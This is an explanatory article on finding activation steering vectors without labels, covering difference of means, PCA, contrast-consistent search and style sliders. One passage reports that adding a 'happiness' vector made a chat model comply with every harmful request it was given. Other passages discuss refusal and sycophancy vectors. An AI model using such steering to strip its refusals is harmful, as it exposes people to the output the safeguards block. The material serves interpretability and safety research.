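# Finding steering vectors in language models without labels, and saying what they mean

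## What is a steering vector, and what does it mean to find one without labels?

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change what it writes. The model's weights and the prompt stay the same. Researchers have used such vectors to make models flatter their users more or less, refuse requests more or less often, or bring up weddings in unrelated conversations. Most of these vectors come from labelled examples. A researcher picks a concept, collects texts that show it and texts that do not, and computes the vector from the difference. A smaller family of methods finds vectors without labels, so the researcher then has to work out what effect each vector has on the model.

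### Activations and the steering equation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, each activation has 1,600 numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer computes something from the activation and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, anything added partway through is available to every later layer. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

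Take the activation h at some layer and token, a steering vector v with the same number of entries, and a single number α. Steering replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

and the run then continues as usual. Whoever steers has to choose α, the layer and the token positions.

The size of the coefficient α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. With α = 2, Meta's Llama 2 7B agreed that eating only dessert at every meal was a great idea, and with α = −2 it advised against it. Larger coefficients made the text worse, according to both human readers and the GPT-4 model that graded the answers, so the researchers narrowed the range.

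The choice of layer matters about as much. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, added a "weddings" vector to one layer of GPT-2-XL at a time and counted wedding-related words. The vector worked even at the first layer, and its effect grew up to layer 6 and then declined. At layer 6, more than 90% of completions contained wedding words, against about 2% without steering. Researchers usually report that the middle layers work best, as in Llama 2 7B, where the peak was around layer 13 of 32. This is only a rough rule, since the peak in GPT-2-XL came early, at layer 6 of 48.

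Turner and colleagues add the vector near the start of the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token position after the prompt. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), reports that steering every token can work better but does more damage to the model's other abilities.

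Adding one fixed vector can only have a sensible effect if concepts correspond to directions. The linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022, is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The strong version covers every feature a network uses, but some models represent the days of the week in a circle, which is evidence against it. Steering needs only the weak version, which covers some features. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, object that the weak version is hard to refute, because if it fails for one concept in one model, it could still hold for other concepts and models. They want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature definition and dataset, which is a sensible standard for claims about steering vectors too.

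### The difference of means

The usual way to get v is to subtract one average from another:

v = (1/n₊) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x⁻)

Here x⁺ runs over the n₊ texts that show the concept, x⁻ runs over the n₋ texts that do not, and h(x) is the activation for text x at one fixed layer and token position.

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands. Two friendly texts give (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 8), with mean (4, 1, 4). Two hostile texts give (1, 1, 8) and (1, 3, 0), with mean (1, 2, 4). Subtracting the hostile mean from the friendly mean gives v = (3, −1, 0). If a new text gives h = (2, 2, 5), the steered activation h + αv is (5, 1, 5) with α = 1, (8, 0, 5) with α = 2, and (−1, 3, 5) with α = −1.

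The third number varies far more across the four texts than the other two, but its mean is 4 in both groups, so it cancels out of v. This cancellation depends on the labels, which divide the texts into groups. Without labels, a method that looks for the direction in which the four activations vary most (the first principal component) would find one that lies almost entirely along the third number.

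In the example, v has length √10, or about 3.16. Some researchers rescale v to length 1 before using it, as in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), and others do not, so the same α can change the activations by different amounts in two papers.

When the examples come in matched pairs, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector. Pairing helps because the subtraction removes whatever the two texts share. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that each appeared twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once ending in the letter of the other answer. They read the activation at that letter.

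In an early step toward this recipe, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for vectors that make a model produce one particular sentence. They started from a random vector and, with the model's weights frozen, adjusted it by gradient descent to make the sentence as probable as possible. In a small 12-layer GPT-2, this worked almost perfectly at layers 6 and 7, even when they added the vector only at the first step of generation. The overlap between output and target fell to 34 out of 100 at the embedding layer, before any processing, and to 7 at the output end. However, each vector was fitted to one sentence and carried over poorly to other inputs.

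Turner and colleagues dropped the optimisation in 2023. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted one activation from the other and added the result to later runs. A vector from a single pair is very noisy, and Panickssery and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which automates writing the contrasting prompts, treats this difference of means over matched prompts as the standard method. The Alignment Forum post *Power Steering: Behavior Steering via Layer to Layer Jacobian* mentions that the effect of these vectors varies a great deal from input to input and that spurious biases can make a vector look better than it is.

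### How much supervision "unsupervised" leaves in

Methods for finding steering vectors differ in how much a person has to supply before the computation starts.

Methods that use labelled sets require the most supervision. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions from existing datasets and used the difference between the model's mean activations on the two groups as a refusal vector. The texts don't have to be paired, but someone has to know which group each one belongs to.

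A researcher can also supply contrast pairs without labels, such as a statement and its negation with no indication of which is true. Burns and colleagues' method, Contrast-Consistent Search, looks for a direction that works as a classifier and gives the two members of each pair probabilities that add up to one. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) calls this unsupervised, and uses the same word for taking principal components of activations on contrasting inputs. But the researcher still wrote the pairs, and if the members of each pair differ in only one respect, the pairs already single out that difference. The missing labels would add only one bit per pair, identifying which member is which.

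Unlabelled text doesn't even come in pairs, so the researcher runs the model over it and uses an algorithm to look for structure in the activations. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Arora and colleagues, whose work Wehner and colleagues describe, used a simpler method. They took a difference of means, but a clustering algorithm, rather than a person, split the activations into the two groups.

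Finding steering vectors without labels can take as little as one prompt. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024) trains vectors on a single prompt, with the sole aim of changing the activations at later layers as much as possible. A method can use this little data and still be supervised. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) also train a vector on one example, but they train it towards a behaviour they have picked in advance.

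Researchers call methods at nearly every point on this scale "unsupervised". Subramani and colleagues describe their method for turning negative restaurant reviews into positive ones as "fully unsupervised", yet it needs 100 labelled sentences for each sentiment. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) has a section on unsupervised language steering, where the vector is the representation of a single language or, when the prompt and answer should be in different languages, the difference between two such representations. Both require texts sorted by language. In computer vision, the position paper *Unlabeled IS NOT Equal to No Human Supervision in Visual Learning* (2026) criticizes the same loose usage and traces how human supervision enters through the data and the learning objective.

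Defined narrowly, extraction is unsupervised when the direction is computed without labels that mark which concept each example shows. Contrast-Consistent Search barely meets this definition, and the sentiment vectors of Subramani and colleagues do not.

The definition covers only extraction, and labels are often used afterwards. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of directions, and someone has to decide which concept each one represents. Wehner and colleagues list the usual methods: a person or a second language model reads the texts on which a direction is most active, or someone strengthens the direction and observes the output. Some researchers score every direction against a dataset labelled for the concept they want, which makes the selection supervised even though the directions were found without labels. Researchers also have to choose the layer and α, and they normally do so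 by measuring a known behaviour. For example, Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and compared the effects on held-out questions with known answers.

When labels come only after the search, the search can find behaviour that nobody thought to look for, whereas a labelled set can only yield the concept its makers had in mind. But a label-free search may also miss the concept someone wants. In Wehner and colleagues' example, an engineer who wants a direction for honesty may go through the whole dictionary and not find one.

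### Acting on a model and having a meaning

When a direction has no label, we have to ask separately what it does inside the model and whether anyone can describe it. We use two working terms for these questions. Mechanistic grounding is how firmly interventions and tracing tie a direction to computation that the model performs. Semantic transparency is how well a short description of the direction predicts what it does on new inputs.

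Grounding has two levels. At the lower level, adding the vector changes the output more than adding a random vector of the same length does. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses this control. At the higher level, researchers also know the path the effect takes through the network. Cheng and colleagues partly reached this level for refusal. In three models, about a tenth of the connections between components from the steering layer onward were enough to reproduce 85% of the steering effect, and the remaining connections alone reproduced almost none of it.

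Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show how much the two levels can differ. They trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Each state included a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then edited the activation at one written state to carry the opposite bit, without changing the written token. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, against about 2% for edits of the same rank elsewhere in the activation. In the first version, they traced the effect to a single attention edge, a link that carries information from an earlier token to a later one. Cutting that edge removed 94% of the effect. In the other version, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect.

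They then tested ordinary steering vectors and got a different result. One vector made Alibaba's Qwen put verbs into the past tense, and another made Llama translate from English into Spanish. They compared each vector's effect with the gain from overwriting the activation, at the steering layer and all later ones, with the activation from a prompt that demonstrates the task properly. The steering vectors achieved 54% of that gain in Qwen and 82% in Llama. But they were 77 and 26 times as long as the difference between the model's activations on improper and proper demonstrations, and when they were shrunk to that length, less than 2% of the gain remained. So the vectors change the model's behavior, but not by recreating the state it would normally be in at that layer. The test covers one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there, so it is a poor guide to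 how common this is, but it does show that a steering vector can work without being what the model normally uses.

The Qwen vector also shows that a direction can affect a model's output without having a name that describes its effect. "Past tense" describes how the researchers made the vector but doesn't identify its specific effect, because a vector built for a different task and scaled to the same length raised the past-tense answers at least as much. A random vector had a much weaker effect. Shih and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations of what the large vectors do but did not find one that fits.

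*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes the opposite case. It studies features, the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders, in Google's Gemma 2 models. Feature 9508 at layer 8 is easy to name because the tokens closest to its direction are all spellings of "primary", and 82% of the tokens that activate it most strongly are on that list. Adding it has almost no effect at low and medium strength. At high strength the model writes "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The paper's score for a feature's effect on the output rises with the probability of the feature's own tokens. For this feature, the score is 0.000005.

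Feature 8827 at layer 22 scores 0.81 on the same measure. Its closest tokens are forms of "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength makes the model continue "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. But none of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly are among its closest tokens. Someone who named it from the texts that activate it would therefore have chosen a different name, and would not have predicted the sentence about the girl from that name.

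## What do the main directions of variation in activations reveal?

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of unlabeled activations varies most, whatever the cause. Researchers have applied it to contrasting pairs of texts, to questions with their answers withheld, and to thirty responses to a single prompt. Their results depended heavily on which texts they used.

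### Principal component analysis on activations

A researcher runs the model on N texts and records its activations at one layer. Each text gives one activation per token, and the researcher has to reduce these to a single list of numbers, either by taking the activation at one token, usually the last, or by averaging over all the tokens (mean pooling). Averaging preserves properties that last through a whole text, such as its tone, but blurs anything tied to a single word.

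The next step is centring. The researcher averages the N lists to get h̄ and subtracts h̄ from each list, so that only the differences between texts remain. The centred lists give the covariance matrix:

C = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ

The covariance matrix C has one row and one column for each number in an activation. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual numbers, and the other entries measure how two numbers vary together. For any direction v of length 1, vᵀCv is the variance of the activations along v. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance. Each later component is the direction with the largest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of C, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues. Thirty texts give at most 29 components with any variance, and researchers usually keep only the top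 one, two or three.

In the earlier example, the four activations were (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 8) for the friendly texts and (1, 1, 8) and (1, 3, 0) for the hostile ones. Their first component is about (0.15, −0.13, 0.98) and accounts for 85% of the total variance. Its cosine similarity with the difference of means, (3, −1, 0), is only 0.18, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

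The opposite vector, (−0.15, 0.13, −0.98), has the same variance. PCA therefore gives only an axis, and somebody has to decide which end is positive.

### Differences between paired texts

Subtracting one text's activation from another's before the analysis removes much of the irrelevant variation. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used this idea in a method called linear artificial tomography, which was inspired by brain scanning. To find a direction for a concept such as truthfulness, they use a template to ask the model how much truthfulness each text contains, and they read the activation at the last token. By default, they pair the texts at random, subtract, rescale each difference to length 1 and run PCA on the differences. They call the first component a reading vector. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough.

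For a behaviour such as honesty, each pair consists of the same instruction and answer under two prompts, one that calls for the behaviour and one that doesn't. Here Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every other difference before running PCA. The example shows why. If we pair each friendly text with the hostile text that has the same third number, that number cancels, as intended, and the differences are (2, −2, 0) and (4, 0, 0). Their mean, (3, −1, 0), is the difference of means, and centring subtracts it. That leaves (−1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), so the first component points along (1, 1, 0), which is how the two pairs differ from each other. If we first reverse the sign of the second difference, centring leaves (3, −1, 0) and (−3, 1, 0), and the first component lies exactly along the difference of means. With more pairs the match is usually only approximate, and the next section covers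 the conditions for it.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) makes the same point with an ideal case, in which one vector turns every negative example into its positive partner. All the differences are then identical, so they have no variance and the first component is undefined. This objection applies only when the differences have fixed signs, and *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a version that avoids it by using random signs. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers a version that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members. Each pair then contributes half its difference and the negative of that half, so centring removes nothing.

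Zou and colleagues' method requires a good deal of input from the researcher, although they describe it as unsupervised. The researcher supplies a template that names the concept, and without it, accuracy fell sharply on a dataset about the pleasantness of everyday scenarios. They also used labels to choose the layer and to decide which end of the axis was positive.

Zou and colleagues nevertheless got strong results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to provoke common misconceptions. Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model picked the right answer 29.9% of the time under standard scoring. Using the reading vector to choose the answer raised this to between 66% and 70%, depending on which small set of example texts they used to find the vector. Some of this gain came from asking about truthfulness explicitly. When they had the model rate the truthfulness of each answer in words, the 70B model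 reached 59.2%. The 13B model reached 50.3% with verbal ratings, about the same as the 50% to 54% from the reading vector. The reading vector's advantage over verbal ratings was largest for the 7B model, at 55% to 59% compared with 32.2%. Zou and colleagues also warn that a small fraction of runs do much worse, because the randomly sampled texts happen to vary in some superficial way and the first component captures that variation.

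These tests only show that a vector can be used for reading. To see whether it also affects the model, Zou and colleagues compared five ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how pleasant a scenario is, in the 13B model. They used each direction to classify scenarios, added it to steer the model's continuations, and removed it to see how far accuracy fell. Logistic regression, which is trained on labels, classified best but had little or no effect on the text. PCA did well in all three tests, and the difference of means did best overall. However, they ran PCA on a dataset that varied mainly in utility, so the choice of data supplied some of the information that labels would provide.

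Another experiment shows that a vector's name can be a poor guide to its effects. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write short scenarios that each evoke one emotion, extracted a vector for each emotion, and added the vectors to the 13B chat model while it answered harmful requests. The model complied with none of the requests when it was unsteered or steered with the sadness vector, but it complied with all of them when steered with the happiness vector.

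Linear artificial tomography is now mostly used as a baseline. Bartoszcze and colleagues (2025) call it a foundational technique in their survey, and *Dialz* (2025), another steering toolkit, still uses PCA on contrast pairs by default. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two methods based on the difference of means had the strongest effects on refusal and bias, ahead of both PCA methods. The results on hallucination were inconclusive.

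The way each method applies its vector may explain much of the gap, which weakens this evidence against PCA. The two leading methods remove their direction from the activations, whereas the PCA methods add theirs. Another method also used the difference of means but added it, and it was not among the strongest.

### Contrast-consistent search and the most prominent feature

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true, even when the model's output is false. They wanted a method that would work where people don't know the answers, so they couldn't rely on labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, instead uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

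The method starts with a set of yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" The researcher writes each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻), and records the activations. One of the two texts is true, but the most obvious difference between them is the last word. Burns and colleagues remove that difference by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation, so the two groups have the same mean. Zou and colleagues use sign flips to preserve the difference of means, because it is the signal for a behaviour such as honesty. Burns and colleagues instead look for the signal in what still varies from question to question.

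Next, a probe (a small classifier) turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Writing p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities of the two texts, training adjusts the weights to make the sum of two terms small, averaged over all the questions:

consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

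The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. This includes the case where p⁺ = p⁻ = 0.5 for every question, which gives no answers. The confidence term rules this out, because it is 0.25 in that case and falls to zero only when one of the probabilities is zero. It is also zero when both probabilities are zero, but then the consistency term is 1. To answer a question, the researcher averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checks whether the result is above 0.5. Neither term determines which side means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. They also sketch a way to choose the assignment without labels.

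Contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time on average across ten datasets and five models. The average excludes a sixth model because it had been trained on most of the datasets. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7%. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prefix full of wrong answers cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while contrast-consistent search stayed at about 83%.

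Burns and colleagues also tried a version without either logical term. They subtracted the normalised activations within each pair, ran PCA on the differences and sorted the questions by whether their value on the first component was positive or negative. This was right 70.1% of the time, almost as often as the full method. They took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature of activations. It also suggests that most of the method's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and that the logical terms add little.

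Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argued that the logical terms cannot single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, let g be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest. A probe that outputs p⁺ = g and p⁻ = 1 − g has a consistency term of (g − g)² = 0. Its confidence term is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is always zero. A probe that detects mentions of animals can therefore get the best possible score. They also proved that, under a corrected version of the training objective, any probe can be turned into one for an arbitrary property without changing its score.

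The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that a probe built from a weighted sum could express them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with experiments on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The prompts were film reviews, and the question was whether each review was positive. With ordinary prompts, the unsupervised methods recovered the sentiment well. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, and accuracy on sentiment dropped to 50%, which is chance. PCA now separated the prompts by the added word, and many runs of contrast-consistent search did so perfectly. The runs differed only in their random starting weights, yet some found the added word and others didn't.

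They admit that no real dataset looks like this. In a more realistic test, each prompt included the opinion of a person named Alice, randomly chosen to be that the review was positive or negative, and described her as an expert whom everyone copies. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. In a test on topic classification, the prompt described Alice's general position but didn't give her answer for each text. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search still learned her opinion on the texts about companies. The size of the effect depends on the model and on how forceful the distraction is. An instruction-tuned T5 model showed an equally clear result only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

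*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts the diagnosis. Normalisation removes the most salient difference within the pairs, the one between the two answer words, but the next most salient difference need not be truth. The paper proposes normalising within clusters of similar activations instead. If the bananas and the sheds form separate clusters, this should remove the difference between them as well. But the method would then find the most prominent remaining difference, which need not be truth either. The objection therefore holds in principle, although better normalisation can make the method more useful in practice.

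### Sampling one prompt thirty times

In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) let the model produce the variation itself, whereas in the methods so far a researcher writes the texts with a concept in mind. They give the model one prompt, such as a request for a message celebrating a project launch, and sample 30 responses at a fairly high temperature (0.9), which makes word choice more random. They record the activations at the second-to-last layer, average them over the tokens of each response, and run PCA on the 30 averages, keeping the top two components. Because the prompt is the same every time, the components can only reflect differences among the responses.

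They then steer the model in both directions along each component and prompt another model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, to name the most prominent stylistic difference between the two resulting texts in one word and identify which text shows more of it. The second answer sets the sign of the axis. For the project launch, Llama labelled one axis "Formality". The message at one end opens "Hey Team!", while the one at the other end opens "Greetings esteemed colleagues" and continues in pompous corporate prose. The formal text is also nearly twice as long, even though it breaks off mid-sentence, so "Verbosity" would also have been a reasonable name.

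To test whether these axes match what people care about, Mallavarapu and Gu asked eight annotators to list up to five style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts. The prompts ranged from descriptions of a thunderstorm to urgent workplace messages. The annotators, who had not seen the axes, made 245 distinct requests. Mallavarapu and Gu then used a separate language model to compare the meanings of the labels and requests, and counted a label as a match if its cosine similarity to a request was at least 0.65.

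For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, averaged over nine repetitions of the sampling, 72.8% of the labels matched an annotator's request (precision). Two axes covered 43.6% of an average annotator's list for a prompt (recall). Annotators asked for 3.9 controls on average, so even two perfect axes would have covered only about 52%.

In a second task, the annotators read the steered texts from both ends of each axis and rated how well the label fitted on a five-point scale. They chose one of the top two points in 75.6% of ratings. Ratings of the same axis were within one point of each other 90.9% of the time. When Mallavarapu and Gu repeated the sampling, the same styles usually reappeared, with a rediscovery rate of 82.5%.

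They also ran PCA on embeddings of the text from a small sentence encoder, instead of on the model's activations. The components then mostly tracked length and shared vocabulary. Precision was 38.4% and recall 21.2%. They conclude that the activations contain stylistic structure that isn't visible on the surface of the text. That may be right, but the comparison changes both the source of the directions and how they were labeled. A direction from a sentence encoder can't be used to steer Qwen, so the labels for the text-only axes can't have come from steered texts, which exaggerate the contrast and make it easier to name.

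How well the method works also depends strongly on the model. Both Qwen models that Mallavarapu and Gu tested had a precision of around 70%, and Llama 3.2 3B did moderately well. DeepSeek-7B-Chat reached only 35.3%, because its top two components mostly tracked the structure and format of the responses. Mallavarapu and Gu suggest that its training put heavy weight on formatting and that style may lie in lower components, but they did not look at those. As in the banana experiment, PCA returned the most prominent differences rather than the ones people asked for, though this time nobody had planted a distraction.

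Precision depends heavily on the matching threshold. In a single run, it was 62.5% at the usual threshold of 0.65, 80% at 0.40 and 35% at 0.85. Only 25% of the labels matched a request exactly. Mallavarapu and Gu defend 0.65 by arguing that "sarcasm" and "snarkiness", which score about 0.68, ought to match. That is reasonable, but they found no natural cut-off, and they call 0.65 a mid-range setting, not an optimal one.

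The labelling model is another weak point. It can use only one word, and it may fall back on a familiar term when the real difference has no simple name. A familiar term is also likely to match someone's request, because each prompt has about a dozen distinct requests on average. Precision therefore measures the labels at least as much as the directions. The ratings of steered texts are better evidence, because annotators compared each label with what the direction did. But each axis was rated only on the prompt it came from, so even a high rating is weak evidence that the label would predict the axis's effect on another prompt.

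In a follow-up a month later, *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) turned the components into sliders in a writing tool, moved the steering to layer 21 and kept up to three components per prompt. The labelling model read unsteered responses from the two ends of each axis, so the study tests whether labels based on unsteered text also describe what steering does. Sixteen people used the sliders to revise drafts and rated the labels as fairly accurate, with a median of 5 on a seven-point scale. When asked whether a slider changed only what its label described, they gave a median of 4.5, which is not reliably above the neutral midpoint. So the labels mostly covered the main effect but missed some of the side effects.

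All 16 participants said the sliders controlled things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. This is the best argument for searching without labels, but it is in tension with the earlier study, which counted an axis as a success when it matched something people had already asked for.

Eight other people compared the slider labels from PCA with labels that GPT5.6-luna, a commercial chat model, had suggested for the same prompts. They preferred the PCA set in 21 of 32 comparisons. Rating labels individually, they judged 81% of the PCA labels and 84% of the chat model's labels useful, and found 29% and 17%, respectively, both useful and unexpected. The comparison was small and covered only the labels' wording, but it shows that a label can look useful even when it isn't derived from activations.

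The labels also overlap, even though the components are at right angles. For a description of a night market, the three sliders were labelled "Vivid", "Sensational" and "Atmosphere". Mallavarapu and Gu, citing Farquhar and colleagues, treat each axis as a hypothesis for the writer to test rather than a true dimension of meaning.

### Variance and use

PCA is computed only from the activations at one layer, so its components don't depend on what later layers do with those activations. Suppose that in the example with three numbers, the later layers use only the first number. A push of length 1 along the first component, which holds 85% of the variance, changes that number by 0.15, while an equal push along the first number alone changes it by 1, even though that number accounts for only 14% of the variance.

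We have reasons to expect such mismatches in real models. Something that an early layer added to the residual stream for a middle layer to use can remain there, still varying from text to text, long after later layers have stopped using it. Conversely, steering along a direction can have a large effect even if activations hardly vary along it over ordinary texts.

Steering can test whether the model uses these directions. The axes in *Sampling Reveals Style* pass a basic test, since annotators could see differences between the two ends. But Mallavarapu and Gu steered at the second-to-last layer, where almost no computation remains, so the result provides little evidence about whether the model uses these directions in earlier computation. They also don't report a comparison with random vectors of the same length, which would show whether high variance makes a direction more effective. In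 preliminary experiments, vectors built from contrasting examples steered the model more strongly than the components did.

Steering strength matters too. *DimSteer* multiplies each slider's value, which ranges from −1.5 to 1.5, by the length of the activation, so a slider at either end of its range adds a vector one and a half times as long as the activation it changes. The activations from the 30 sampled responses probably differ by much less than that. We can use their variance to pick an axis to try, but not to predict what the model will do so far outside the observed range.

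## When does a label-free direction match a difference of means?

The first principal component of a set of activations can lie along the difference of means or at right angles to it, depending on how far apart the two groups are compared with the variation within each group. Pairing the texts changes this ratio by an amount that is simple to calculate.

### Unpaired texts

Suppose half of the texts show a concept and half don't. Let δ be the difference of means and W the covariance matrix within a group, averaged over the two groups. The overall mean lies halfway between the group means, so each centred activation is either δ/2 + e or −δ/2 + e, where e is the text's deviation from its own group's mean. The covariance matrix C is the average of each centred activation times its own transpose. The mixed terms drop out because e averages to zero in each group, and the sign of δ/2 cancels in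 the product. This leaves

C = W + ¼δδᵀ

The second term adds variance only along δ, equal to a quarter of δ's squared length. If W has the same variance in every direction, this is enough to make δ the first component, given enough texts. If W has more variance in some other direction than along δ, the added variance has to exceed the difference.

Suppose there are two axes, δ has length 2 and lies on axis 1, and the within-group variance is 0.5 on axis 1 and 4 on axis 2. The second term adds 1 to the variance on axis 1, so the total variances are 1.5 and 4. The first component therefore lies along axis 2, where both groups have the same mean, and misses the concept. If the activations are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the means on axis 1 would still sort 92% of the texts correctly. PCA would find axis 1 only if δ were longer than √14, or about 3.7.

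In this example, variation along δ is independent of variation along the other axis. When the two are correlated, the first component tilts away from δ even if the concept accounts for most of the variance. An uneven mix of texts also makes a match less likely, because the factor ¼ falls to 0.09 if only a tenth of the texts show the concept.

Some datasets meet the condition. PCA came close to the difference of means in Zou and colleagues' utility experiment, where the texts varied mainly in utility. Panickssery and colleagues cite a sentiment study by Tigges and colleagues in which the two methods gave similar vectors. But in the earlier example of friendly and hostile texts, the difference between the groups accounts for only 2.5 of a total variance of 19.5.

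### Matched pairs

Now pair each text that shows the concept with one that doesn't, and subtract. Each difference is δ plus a residual, which is the first text's deviation minus the second's. Let R be the covariance matrix of the residuals. If we give each difference a random sign, the differences average to about zero, so centring changes little. The signs cancel when we multiply each difference by its own transpose, and the covariance is

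δδᵀ + R

If the two texts in a pair have nothing in common, R is 2W, and the residual variances are 1 and 8. The totals are then 4 + 1 = 5 on axis 1 and 8 on axis 2, so the first principal component is still axis 2. If the paired texts are instead nearly alike in whatever axis 2 measures, the subtraction cancels that shared variation, and the residual variance on axis 2 drops from 8 to, say, 0.5. The totals are then 5 and 0.5, so the first component is axis 1, the concept direction.

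The pairing thus provides some of the information that labels would. It ensures that each pair has one text from each group and that the two texts differ in little else. Random pairing, the default in linear artificial tomography, ensures neither. In about half of the random pairs, both texts come from the same group. The differences then have covariance 2C, so PCA finds the same direction as it does for unpaired texts, unless rescaling the differences changes the result.

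The result needs random signs, because centring removes δ when the signs are fixed, as it did with the friendly and hostile pairs. In the covariance, this subtracts δδᵀ and leaves only R, by an identity that *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) gives for PCA in general. In the two-axis example, the remaining variances are 1 and 0.5. The first component is still axis 1, but only because the size of the shift happens to vary from pair to pair. If the residual variances were 0.5 and 1 instead, fixed signs would give axis 2, while random signs would give total variances of 4.5 and 1, and so still give axis 1.

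Leaving out the centring works as well as random signs. *Large Signal Libraries* (2026), a paper about trading signals, proves when the first component of uncentred data is exactly the mean direction. Variation along the mean must be uncorrelated with variation at right angles to it, and the mean direction must carry more of the total than any direction at right angles. The paper also notes that a direction can come first before centring but not after.

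Even when the pairs are known, not knowing which member of each pair shows the concept can decide the result. In Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice pairs, the two members differ in their answer letter, "A" or "B", so the activations always separate by letter, and subtracting one member from the other doesn't remove the letter's effect. If "A" is the answer that shows the behaviour in half of the questions, each difference is δ + a or δ − a, where a is the difference between the two letters. Someone with labels can average these differences, which cancels a. Without labels, the covariance contains δδᵀ + aaᵀ. If a has length 3, δ has length 2 and they are at right angles, the variance is 9 along the letter direction and 4 along the behaviour direction, so PCA returns the letter direction.

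Contrast-consistent search avoids this problem by first subtracting the average activation for each answer word. But that works only when the researcher already knows what the unwanted difference is.

Paired data were not enough for PCA to work well in a test on images either. *SwordBench* (2026) compared methods for finding a watermark direction in CLIP, a model that links images and text. It scored them by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With pairs from a single class of images, PCA reached 0.66 and two linear classifiers trained on labels reached 1.0. With unpaired images from all classes, PCA reached 0.59 and the classifiers 0.99.

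*EasySteer* chooses the positive end of the axis by comparing the average projections of the positive and negative examples, and reverses the vector if the positive average is lower. This step uses the example labels, which were not used to extract the vector.

### A comparison on seven behaviours

In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) argue that the difference of means is the best steering vector one can get from contrast pairs. Writing h₊ and h₋ for the activations of the two members of a pair, they look for the vector v that minimises the average of

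‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

The average squared distance between the steered negative activation, h₋ + v, and its positive partner, h₊, is smallest when v equals the average of h₊ − h₋, which is the difference of means. This holds for any distribution of pairs with finite means, because an average minimises squared error.

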